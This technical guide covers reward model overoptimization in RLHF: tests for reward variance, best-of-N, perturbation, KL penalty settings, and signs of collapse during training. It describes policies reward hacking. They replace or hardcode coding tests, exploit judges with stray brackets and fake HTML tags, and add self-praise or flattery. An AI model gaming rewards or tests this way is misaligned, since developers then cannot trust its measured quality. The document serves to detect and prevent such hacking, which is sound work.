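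In one experiment, researchers compressed the scores of their gold reward model without changing the ranking, which kept its accuracy perfect but cut its variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The policy, Pythia-2.8B, improved much more slowly with the compressed model than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than the original gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the less accurate models and could start to fall.

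After one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. These figures are weak evidence of how strong the relation is in general, because they come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow.

Low variance is a better predictor of a slow run than of a collapse. High variance can be dangerous if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. It raised the proxy reward the most, but without a matching rise in the gold reward.

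This test needs no labels. A team can sample ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts, compute the variance of the scores for each prompt, and average the results. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so the team has to put reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A simple way is to divide each model's average by the variance of all its scores pooled across prompts. The team needs to repeat the test for each new policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and barely distinguish another's.

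The argument that a small spread in rewards slows learning is weaker for GRPO, which rescales rewards to cancel out differences in spread. But this rescaling also enlarges tiny differences between rewards, which may be mostly noise when the reward model barely separates the answers.

### A best-of-N trial

A best-of-N trial puts the reward model under mild optimization without training anything. For example, a team can sample 256 answers to each of 100 prompts and score them all with the reward model. For each prompt, the team then picks the top-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and an independent judge rates the picks, which takes at most 500 judgments. If the ratings rise and then fall as the sample grows, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger sample has started to produce worse answers.

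If the team has the resources to rate every answer, it can get a smoother curve from the same sample. The answer with the i-th lowest reward out of 256 has the highest reward in a fraction C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(256, N) of all possible groups of N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's rating by this fraction and summing the results gives the expected rating of the highest-reward answer in a group of N, for any N up to 256.

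*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, so a curve that has clearly turned down should not recover at a larger N. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), true quality also rose and then fell under the standard method.

Reward models can start picking worse answers even when there are few to choose from. Frick and colleagues tried up to 32 answers per prompt, and on a programming benchmark many reward models were already picking worse answers as the number grew. An average over several domains could hide this decline, so it is better to plot each domain separately.

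The trial can also reveal differences that accuracy doesn't measure. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the gold reward barely declined with one gold model, but with another it declined for nearly every proxy. This difference appeared even when the proxies had similar accuracy.

A hundred prompts may be too few to detect a small decline. If the judge compares each pick with a fixed reference answer, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,000 prompts. The judge should be trained on different data from the reward model and preferably use a different base model. Otherwise it may share the reward model's mistakes and rate the bad picks highly.

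A downturn in answer quality during best-of-n sampling is a strong warning, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that the reward model will hold up in reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 256 answers shifts the output distribution by only about 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning can shift it much further. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the reward model that was best at picking one of 16 answers hardly improved the policy in PPO.

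### Perturbation tests

Another approach is to make small changes to a prompt or answer that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and see whether the reward model's confidence drops. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this idea, using ten kinds of changes. Some imitate users' habits, such as putting words in quotation marks for emphasis or adding extra spaces around punctuation, and others alter the style of the answers.

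The test measures the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer, which is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the scores it gives the two answers. If a change shrinks the gap between the scores from 2 to 0.5, confidence falls from 88% to 62%. Accuracy would not show this drop because the ranking is still correct.

For each pair of answers, the team subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get the effect size. For example, if the average drop over 200 pairs is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.15, the effect size is 0.2.

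To check whether chance could explain such a drop, the test randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference and recomputes the result, repeating this many times. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise, so the flipped data show what chance alone produces. In this example, about 2 of 999 random versions would match or exceed the real result, giving a p-value of (2 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.003. Zang and colleagues reject a reward model only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a limit set in advance. They also correct for testing ten kinds of changes, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

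One weakness of the test is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's typical score gap shrinks from 10 to 8, its confidence stays above 99.9%, so the test result will barely change. A team should therefore compare two reward models this way only if their scores have similar scales.

Zang and colleagues report that the weaknesses they measured also affected the policies trained with those reward models. However, a fixed list of everyday changes tests a reward model less severely than a policy that searches for high scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even top-ranked reward models can score meaningless text above good answers.

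### Inspecting the highest-scoring answers

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so they are worth reading before the run. A team can sort the starting policy's answers by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and check whether the top group is less correct, longer or more repetitive than the rest.

The best evidence for this test comes from an October 2026 study of on-policy distillation, a method in which a smaller model, the student, learns from a teacher model's reactions to its answers. The training signal in the study was the teacher, not a reward model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Training favors tokens for which the teacher's probability is high relative to the student's. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat this signal as an implicit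 reward and compare a healthy run with one that collapsed:

| | Healthy run | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
| Student | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Top group before training | More often correct, shorter | Almost never correct, long, repetitive |
| Accuracy, before and after | 20.9%, 37.1% | 0.2%, 5.4% |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 12.5%, 16.5% | 4.1%, 99.4% |
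| Severely repetitive answers | 0%, 0% | 4.2%, 38.0% |

(The last three rows are results on recent AIME mathematics competitions.)

The ranking distinguished the two runs before training began. The collapsed student's accuracy rose slightly, so a team watching only accuracy would have missed the failure. Reading the teacher's own answers would not have helped either, because only 2.1% of them hit the length limit and none were severely repetitive. Two larger Qwen3 teachers produced a similar failure.

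Further experiments suggest that the highly ranked bad answers caused the collapse. A student that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning rarely wrote such answers, and its run with the same teacher did not collapse. The original student's run also recovered when the researchers ignored answers that reached the length limit.

This comparison covers only a few runs with small models on mathematics, and the researchers already knew which setup would fail. A reward model also scores a whole answer, while the teacher scored each token. Long stretches of repeated text are easy to predict, which may be why the teacher scored them highly, and a reward model may not share that weakness. The same check should work in principle, but nobody has shown how reliably it predicts collapse with reward models.

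To test a reward model, a team could sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and rank them by reward within each prompt, so that answers to easy prompts don't fill the top group. Software can measure length and repetition in all 8,000 answers, and a person can read 50 from the top group and 50 from the middle.

The test can't reliably find tricks that the starting policy almost never uses. If one answer in 10,000 contains a certain trick, a sample of 8,000 answers has a 45% chance of missing it. Shang and colleagues prove that scores for sufficiently rare answers hardly affect training, but the rarity required increases exponentially with the length of the run, so their result gives little reassurance about long runs.

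### Forecasting from small runs

All the tests so far examine the reward model or the starting policy. Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a small model and use the results to predict what will happen to a larger one. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack* for programming tasks in which the policy could cheat. In one setup, it could replace the tests that checked its code with tests it had written. In the other, it could write code that returned the right outputs only for the example tests it had seen. They tried to predict the onset of cheating, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers cheat.

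For each programming problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy solves it, cheats or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities, including those for other problems, because learning to cheat on one problem can spread to others. It learns the size of these effects from real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely times for cheating to begin in a new training setup.

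The full dataset contains 325 training runs across 33 setups and took about 9,000 GPU hours to collect. The main test used only part of the dataset. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used to predict the onset for eight new setups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each new setup were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs with identical settings vary a good deal.

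The rate of cheating before training did not by itself predict when cheating would set in. One policy that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Sampling more answers per problem made cheating set in earlier, probably because the policy discovered the trick sooner. Starting with easy problems also made it set in earlier. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, cheating set in nearly twice as late on average with these as with four standard orderings.

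SimHack concerns loopholes in coding tests and has not been tested on learned reward models. A program computed the reward in its runs, so there was no preference data whose amount or domain could matter. A detector could also label each answer as cheating or not. Exploitation of a learned reward model is often a matter of degree, such as slightly more flattery or padding in each answer, so someone would have to set a threshold before a simulator could count it.

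## Setting the KL penalty and the KL budget

A reward model that passes every test will still overrate some of the answers a policy could learn to write. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving toward those answers. The same penalty coefficient, β, can allow very different amounts of drift, depending on how the software estimates KL divergence, where it applies the penalty, and how widely the reward model's scores vary.

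### Estimating KL divergence

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so the software estimates it by averaging the log ratio over answers the policy has just generated. The log ratio is an answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. If these are −80 and −92, the log ratio is 12, and the policy is about 160,000 times as likely as the reference policy to generate that answer.

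The log ratio for a single answer is negative when training has made that answer less likely, but the true average is never negative. The batch estimate can also be noisy. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over 256 answers is uncertain by about 1.2 nats either way.

GRPO usually estimates KL with a different formula, the average of u − 1 − ln u, where u is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. Over the policy's own answers, u averages 1, so the first two terms cancel on average and leave −ln u, the log ratio. No single value can be negative, which often makes the estimate steadier.

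### In the reward or in the loss

With PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives the standard form:

reward = score − β × log ratio

The algorithm then treats the result like any other reward. With GRPO, developers more often leave the reward unchanged and add the KL estimate to the loss, so that each update pushes directly toward a lower estimate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in experiments discussed further below.

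The plain log ratio doesn't work in the loss. Its gradient averages to zero over the policy's own answers, because the probabilities always add up to 1. GRPO's formula does pull the policy back, but only weakly where the policy has changed most, because it multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by 1 − u, which never exceeds 1. Suppose the policy has made a token 22,000 times as likely as it was, a log ratio of 10. The penalty for that token would be 10β in the reward, but in the loss its gradient is scaled by just under β, and that would hardly increase if the token became a million times as likely. Tang and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found biased gradients with several common estimators.

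GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, but it does not rescale a KL penalty placed in the loss. In units of the original score, the penalty per nat is therefore β times that standard deviation, so it is weakest on prompts where the reward model gives the answers nearly the same score.

### What clipping gives up

A few answers with very large log ratios can dominate a batch's KL estimate, so some developers clip the log ratio at a threshold τ. Suppose 99% of answers have a log ratio of 2 and 1% have a log ratio of 100. The true KL divergence is 2.98 nats. Clipping at τ = 20 lowers the estimate to 2.18 nats, and sampling more answers doesn't correct the error.

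Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances this bias against the noise. Raising τ slightly increases their limit on the sampling error by an amount proportional to a number α, and reduces the bias in proportion to the share of answers beyond τ. The two balance when that share is

2α = 2 × (√(L/2n) + √(L/2nk))

Here n is the number of prompts, k is the number of answers to each, and L is ln(4/δ), where δ is the chance that the limit fails. With eight answers per prompt and a δ of 5%, the rule clips a quarter of the log ratios for 256 prompts and 4% for 10,000. For 16 prompts, it sets the threshold to zero, which removes the penalty.

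This rule is designed to estimate the objective accurately, not to prevent exploitation. Clipping caps the KL penalty on any one answer at βτ. With β at 0.05 and τ at 20, the penalty cannot exceed one point, however far the policy has moved toward the answer, so an exploit that adds two points of reward still gains at least one. Clipping a quarter of a training batch would therefore be risky. A team that does clip should at least log the unclipped KL divergence too.

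### Penalty, budget and early stopping

A penalty sets a price per nat, and the policy settles where further gains in reward no longer cover the price. A simple case shows how sensitive the result is to β. If the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the policy that best satisfies the objective has a KL divergence of

K = s²/(2β²)

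With s at 1, a β of 0.5 allows a KL divergence of 2 nats, a β of 0.1 allows 50 and a β of 0.05 allows 200. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence, and so does doubling s, the spread of the scores. Real runs usually end at a lower KL divergence.

A hard budget fixes K and lets β vary. For every budget, some β puts the optimum exactly at the limit (here, β = s/√(2K)), so in theory the penalty and the budget select the same policy. In practice, a budget is more convenient because it keeps its meaning when a team switches to a reward model with a different scale.

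With early stopping, the team trains without limiting the policy's KL divergence, saves checkpoints, and keeps an early one, chosen by its KL divergence or by an independent measure of quality. A policy stopped at 10 nats while its divergence is still growing may differ from one that has settled at 10 nats under a penalty, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Developers often approximate a budget with a controller that adjusts β during the run. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) introduced a common version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

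error = (measured KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target KL is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the cap applies and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β takes 35 such updates. Verma's field guide describes runs whose entropy collapsed within 20 to 50 steps. At one adjustment per step, β would be only about 50% higher after 20 steps. The controller also lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, so a target that is too high pushes the policy toward it.

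### A budget from the number of comparisons

Under the law for data scale described earlier, the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M each set a ceiling on the gold reward. Extra budget stops helping at about the point where the two meet, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends letting the budget grow as

K ≈ ln(pM)

where p is the share of labeled answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one invites overoptimization.

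| Comparisons (M) | Budget if p = 1 | Budget if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 20,000 | 9.9 nats | 5.3 nats |
| 90,000 | 11.4 nats | 6.8 nats |

The rule expresses the effects of both data scale and domain mismatch in nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to the budget, while a hundredfold drop in p removes 4.6. If code makes up 1% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, p is at most about 0.01 for a code prompt. The budget is then at most 6.9 nats for code prompts, compared with up to 11.5 for the others. A single β for the whole run can't enforce both limits, which is a reason to track KL divergence separately for each domain.

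These numbers are too uncertain to use directly as training settings, because nobody has measured p for a real dataset and the two columns differ by a factor of about two. Even if p were known, the theory would leave a wide range. The construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that a policy can approach the ceiling has ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(pM). For 20,000 comparisons and p = 1, that is 5.3 nats instead of 9.9. At p = 0.01 the guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires p√(2M) to be at least 4.

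The experiments can't resolve this either. Their fits describe the peak gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of 8 nats, and no reweighting of 8,192 answers can give more than 9, so the two larger budgets for p = 1 exceed any KL divergence tested in the experiments.

The most serious problem is that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that PPO took far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve and to decline afterward. Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with ln N. PPO builds each update on the one before, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A team that stopped PPO at 7.6 nats would probably give up much of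 the possible improvement.

A small KL budget does not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behavior. They found proxy reward more useful than KL divergence for comparing PPO and best-of-N. At the same proxy reward, PPO at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-N, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

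The rule is more useful for scaling a budget that already works. Suppose a team's policy peaked at 40 nats with 20,000 comparisons, and the team now has 200,000 of the same kind. If the best budget for reinforcement learning grows in proportion to ln(pM), it should rise to about 49 nats for p = 1 or 57 for p = 0.01, so not knowing p matters much less here. The proportionality is still an assumption, since Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

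A budget may also carry over between policies. When Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that, in runs without a reference policy, Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters tolerated KL divergences at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely. Each setting had only one run, so some of this difference may be chance.

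### Evidence that the penalty adds little

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β in PPO, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the run level off earlier, but on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence would therefore have given the same gold reward. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They set β to zero in all their other experiments.

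Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slows drift from the starting policy, and they say they don't know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 also did not close the lineage gap in the RewardBench 2 experiment. In the simple case above, that change would multiply the KL divergence of the optimum by 2.4, so an overly strong penalty doesn't seem to explain the gap. This result doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

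Many developers have since dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without it on tasks where a program checks the answers, while Kimi K2 kept it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that the β values used with GRPO on such tasks fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and then, in several projects, to zero. These tasks use no learned reward model that the policy could exploit. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade recipe dropped the penalty even with a learned reward model, on prompts chosen to match the reward model's training data.

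### Errors that no KL penalty can contain

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty of any strength can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the reference policy's answers by more than t points is 1/t³. Suppose also that a new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only from the reference policy's answers that are overrated by at least 10,000 points. Those errors add at least 10 points to the new policy's average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02 nats. A policy that samples even more overrated answers, but less often, can get the same gain with a smaller divergence, so a stronger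 penalty doesn't solve the problem.

The reference policy writes such answers once in a trillion times and the new policy writes them once in a thousand, which makes them a billion times as likely. Their log ratio is ln(10⁹), or 20.7, but it applies to only one answer in a thousand, so the total KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points.

If a policy writes an answer overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers, its average proxy reward rises by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. A policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by writing even more overrated answers even less often, so raising the KL penalty coefficient β doesn't help. The gold reward hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

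If the chance of an error larger than t instead falls exponentially, as e^−t, the log ratio grows as fast as the error, and a gain of 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however the policy obtains it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed in this sense and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty keeps raising the gold reward.

This result concerns which policies an objective favors, and training may never find those policies. Reinforcement learning only reinforces answers the policy samples, and the policy won't directly sample a one-in-a-trillion answer. The failure is also milder than collapse as defined here, because the policy ends up no better than it started rather than worse. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. The danger is greater with a homemade reward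 that has no upper limit, but capping the reward removes the danger.

### Evidence that the penalty helps

A KL penalty is easiest to justify when the answers can't be checked for accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* describes training a model to give the same information when users phrase a question differently. The reward measured the overlap in wording between answers to different versions of a question, so a policy could maximize it by giving the same useless answer every time. For short questions with known answers, the researchers added a reward for accuracy and set β to zero. For long answers, which had no accuracy reward, they set β to 0.05 to prevent reward hacking. The share of the Llama model's answers that a judge model rated correct rose from 74% to 78% after training on one long-answer dataset and fell from 61% to 59%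 on another. The policy evidently didn't collapse, but without a matching run at β = 0, we can't tell whether the penalty was the reason.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* comes closer to a controlled test. With a KL penalty, Pythia-2.8B trained stably at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, it overoptimized even at a twentieth of that rate. Reducing PPO's clip range to 0.0001 didn't prevent the overoptimization. The researchers attribute the difference to the KL penalty growing as the policy drifts, which pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards further drift. This supports using a KL penalty rather than an entropy bonus, but doesn't directly show that a KL penalty is better than using neither.

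Ackermann and colleagues made that last comparison, using Qwen2.5 models and three kinds of reward. The table also includes their own alternative to the penalty, gradient regularization:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
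| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

(The rows for learned reward models give win rates against reference answers. The others give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.)

With a learned reward model or a judge, the KL penalty helped at every size in the table. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made no clear difference for the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. The worst result came from training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge without a penalty, which reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The judge was given the correct answer to every problem, but in similar runs the policy exploited the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML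 tags.

The results with learned reward models contradict the view that a penalty is only a form of early stopping, because the penalty added 8.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter policy even though the penalized and unpenalized runs both used early stopping. The algorithm likely explains the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so PPO's built-in limit on policy changes was absent and only the penalty restrained the policy. They also used the same model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to label the comparisons and judge the results, which may inflate the scores of all the trained policies.

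### Resetting the reference policy

Training against a fixed reference policy eventually stalls, because the penalty for drift cancels any further gain in reward. A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy every so many steps, so the penalty starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a Skywork reward model providing the gold reward. These are win rates against reference summaries:

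| Policy | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets may just be an indirect way of weakening the penalty. By the odds formula given earlier, i stages with the same β have the same optimum as one long run with β/i. For instance, ten stages at 0.3 would have the same optimum as a single run at 0.03.

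In the experiments with Pythia 1B, however, no fixed β that the researchers tried matched the runs with resets. A schedule that lowered β to β/i at each stage and kept the original reference policy did better than a fixed β, but still not as well as resets. The optimum is the same in all these cases, so the difference must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues observed that late in each stage, after the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. The next stage then started from a region where the reward model's scores were more trustworthy.

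Resets require many more training steps, and they didn't help in every setting. With the learned reward model on general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter policy reached 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with an ordinary penalty. Resets also remove any limit on total drift. A team that uses them should keep measuring KL divergence from the original policy, because the KL term in the training objective covers only the drift since the last reset.

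### Penalizing the gradient

Gradient regularization drops the reference policy and instead subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. The reasoning is that true quality should change little between nearly identical answers. If the reward model gives two such answers very different scores, at least one score is wrong, and a policy at a narrow peak is probably exploiting the error.

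The software computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. It then divides the difference between the two gradients by the distance moved to work out how to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In one setup, this raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

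It beat the KL penalty in every row of the table above, with the largest margins against a judge. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the advantage was greatest with the weaker ones, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

The proof behind gradient regularization assumes that answers vary continuously, which text doesn't. More importantly, a reward model can be wrong over a broad region as well as at a sharp peak. If its score rises gradually with answer length, for example, gradient regularization would not stop the policy from exploiting that error. Domain mismatch could plausibly produce such errors, so the method needs testing with mismatched reward models before it replaces the KL penalty there. The published comparisons come from the method's inventors and cover models only up to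 3 billion parameters.

### Running a β sweep

No formula gives the right β, so a team has to try several values. Everything else that affects drift should stay the same: the reward model and its score scale, the prompts, the starting policy, the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt, the KL formula and where the penalty is applied. An adaptive controller has to be off because it would change β during the run.

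The table of budgets can supply a cautious first value for β. With 20,000 comparisons and a within-prompt score standard deviation of 1, β = s/√(2K) gives between 0.22 and 0.31. Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL budget than that, so the sweep should repeatedly halve β, for example 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and include a run at zero for comparison. Ackermann and colleagues searched between 0.03 and 0.15 for most of their runs with a fixed reference policy, and between 0.2 and 0.5 with resets. The team should extend the range if the best value lies at either end.

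Five full runs would take 3,840 GPU hours at the rate reported for RewardBench 2. It would take less compute to run the sweep on a smaller policy with the same reward model, then repeat the best two values at full size. Policies of different sizes peaked at similar KL divergences, which supports this plan, but the Pythia results are a reason to keep the full-size repeat.

To choose among the runs, the team needs a score that was not used in training, because the proxy reward is always highest under the weakest penalty. Human ratings would be best, and an independent judge, as in the best-of-N trial, is the usual substitute. With 500 held-out prompts, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on the same prompts also inflates the winner's score, which is partly due to luck. In the bound by Tang and colleagues, choosing among 50 checkpoints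 widens the allowance for sampling error by about a third. Scoring the winner on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased win rate.

Plotting the independent score against KL divergence instead of training steps helps show whether the penalty does more than early stopping. If the curves for different values of β coincide, the penalty is only acting as early stopping, and the team can use a weak one and pick the best checkpoint. If a stronger penalty gives a higher curve, it improves the score at the same KL divergence, which early stopping can't do. As in the best-of-N trial, each domain needs its own plot.

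Each run should continue until the score has clearly fallen over several evaluations, since a single dip may be noise. The final run can stop somewhat before the peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, a policy at 64% of the peak's KL divergence has about 98% of the possible gain. Overshooting the peak by 44% also loses only about 2%, but the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so the loss can grow without showing in the training reward.

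## Signs of collapse to watch during the run

A β sweep shows where earlier runs peaked, but the final run may peak sooner or later, and a team can't tell which from the training reward. The team therefore needs other measurements during the run. Independent judgment of the answers is the most reliable, but it is expensive and usually confirms a decline only after it has begun. Tracking answer length and KL divergence at every step takes almost no extra compute, but many things besides a failing reward model can change them.

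### An independent score next to the proxy reward

The team holds out several hundred prompts from the policy's training. At each checkpoint, the policy answers these prompts, and an independent judge compares each answer with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The judge is chosen the same way as for the best-of-N trial. The policy's win rate starts at 50%.

The proxy reward is on a different scale from the judge's win rate, so it helps to convert it to a win rate too, by counting how often the reward model scores the new answer above the old one. Some gap between the two rates is normal, because training favors answers that the reward model scores highly. In a healthy run, both rates rise and then level off together. It is a warning sign if the reward model's rate keeps climbing while the judge's rate stalls or falls.

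The judge's rate can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new version of the judge model or a different sampling temperature. Rejudging a fixed set of old answers at every checkpoint reveals a change in the judge model, because the result for that set should otherwise stay the same.

A judge that shares the reward model's bias is harder to notice. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a reward with a planted bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, this policy scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same patterns.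 At least one of the independent measures should therefore be something a program can check.

### Reward model accuracy on current answers

The team can repeat its pre-run accuracy test on pairs of answers from the current checkpoint. The reward model's accuracy should stay within sampling error of its result on the starting policy's answers. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a change in reasoning format can lower a reward model's accuracy, and training can change the format considerably.

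Accuracy may fall before the win rate does, because the reward model can start misranking answers while the ones it overrates are still a minority. This order is plausible, but I would not call it established.

Accuracy can also fall without a new fault in the reward model. As the policy improves and loses variety, its two answers become more alike and harder to rank. The team can check for this by having the judge label the same pairs again with the two answers swapped. If the judge contradicts itself more often than earlier in the run, the pairs have become harder to rank.

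Accuracy can also recover while the run gets worse. It drops most when about half the answers end with the same overrated phrase. Once every answer ends with it, the phrase adds the same amount to both scores and no longer affects the ranking. Comparing new answers with the starting policy's avoids this problem, which is another reason to track the two win rates.

### Why KL divergence can look normal

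The team should compute KL divergence without clipping on held-out prompts, separately for each domain. In a healthy run, KL rises and then levels off if there is a KL penalty, and keeps growing smoothly if there isn't. The growth rate is the change in KL between two checkpoints divided by the number of steps between them. A sudden jump to several times the usual rate deserves attention.

Longer answers raise KL even if nothing else changes, because the KL of an answer is a sum over its tokens. The reading also depends on whether the software reports KL per token or per answer. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) describes a target of 6 nats per token, which would be 600 nats for a 100-token answer. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same token gets a different probability each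 time. Huang and colleagues turned it off because it makes the KL penalty unreliable.

A policy's behavior can change a lot while its KL divergence stays small. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a flattering tone, which a policy can adopt with very little increase in KL divergence.

Suppose the starting policy ends 5% of its answers with a sentence praising the answer, and the trained policy does so 95% of the time. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is

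0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 nats

In a 300-token answer, that is less than 0.01 nats per token. If the reward model overrates such endings by one point, the average reward rises by 0.9, while the KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.05 is only 0.13. A harmless change in wording that adds 0.05 nats to every token would total 15 nats, more than five times as much as the exploit. A team that stops runs at 10 nats would therefore stop the harmless run and let the one with the exploit continue.

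### Length, repetition and variety

Most degenerate text is detectable from three numbers: the average answer length, the share of answers that hit the length limit, and the share of four-word sequences that already appeared earlier in the same answer. A 103-word answer has 100 four-word sequences, so if only 70 are distinct, its repetition rate is 30%. In a healthy run, the average length may drift before settling, while the other two numbers stay close to their starting values.

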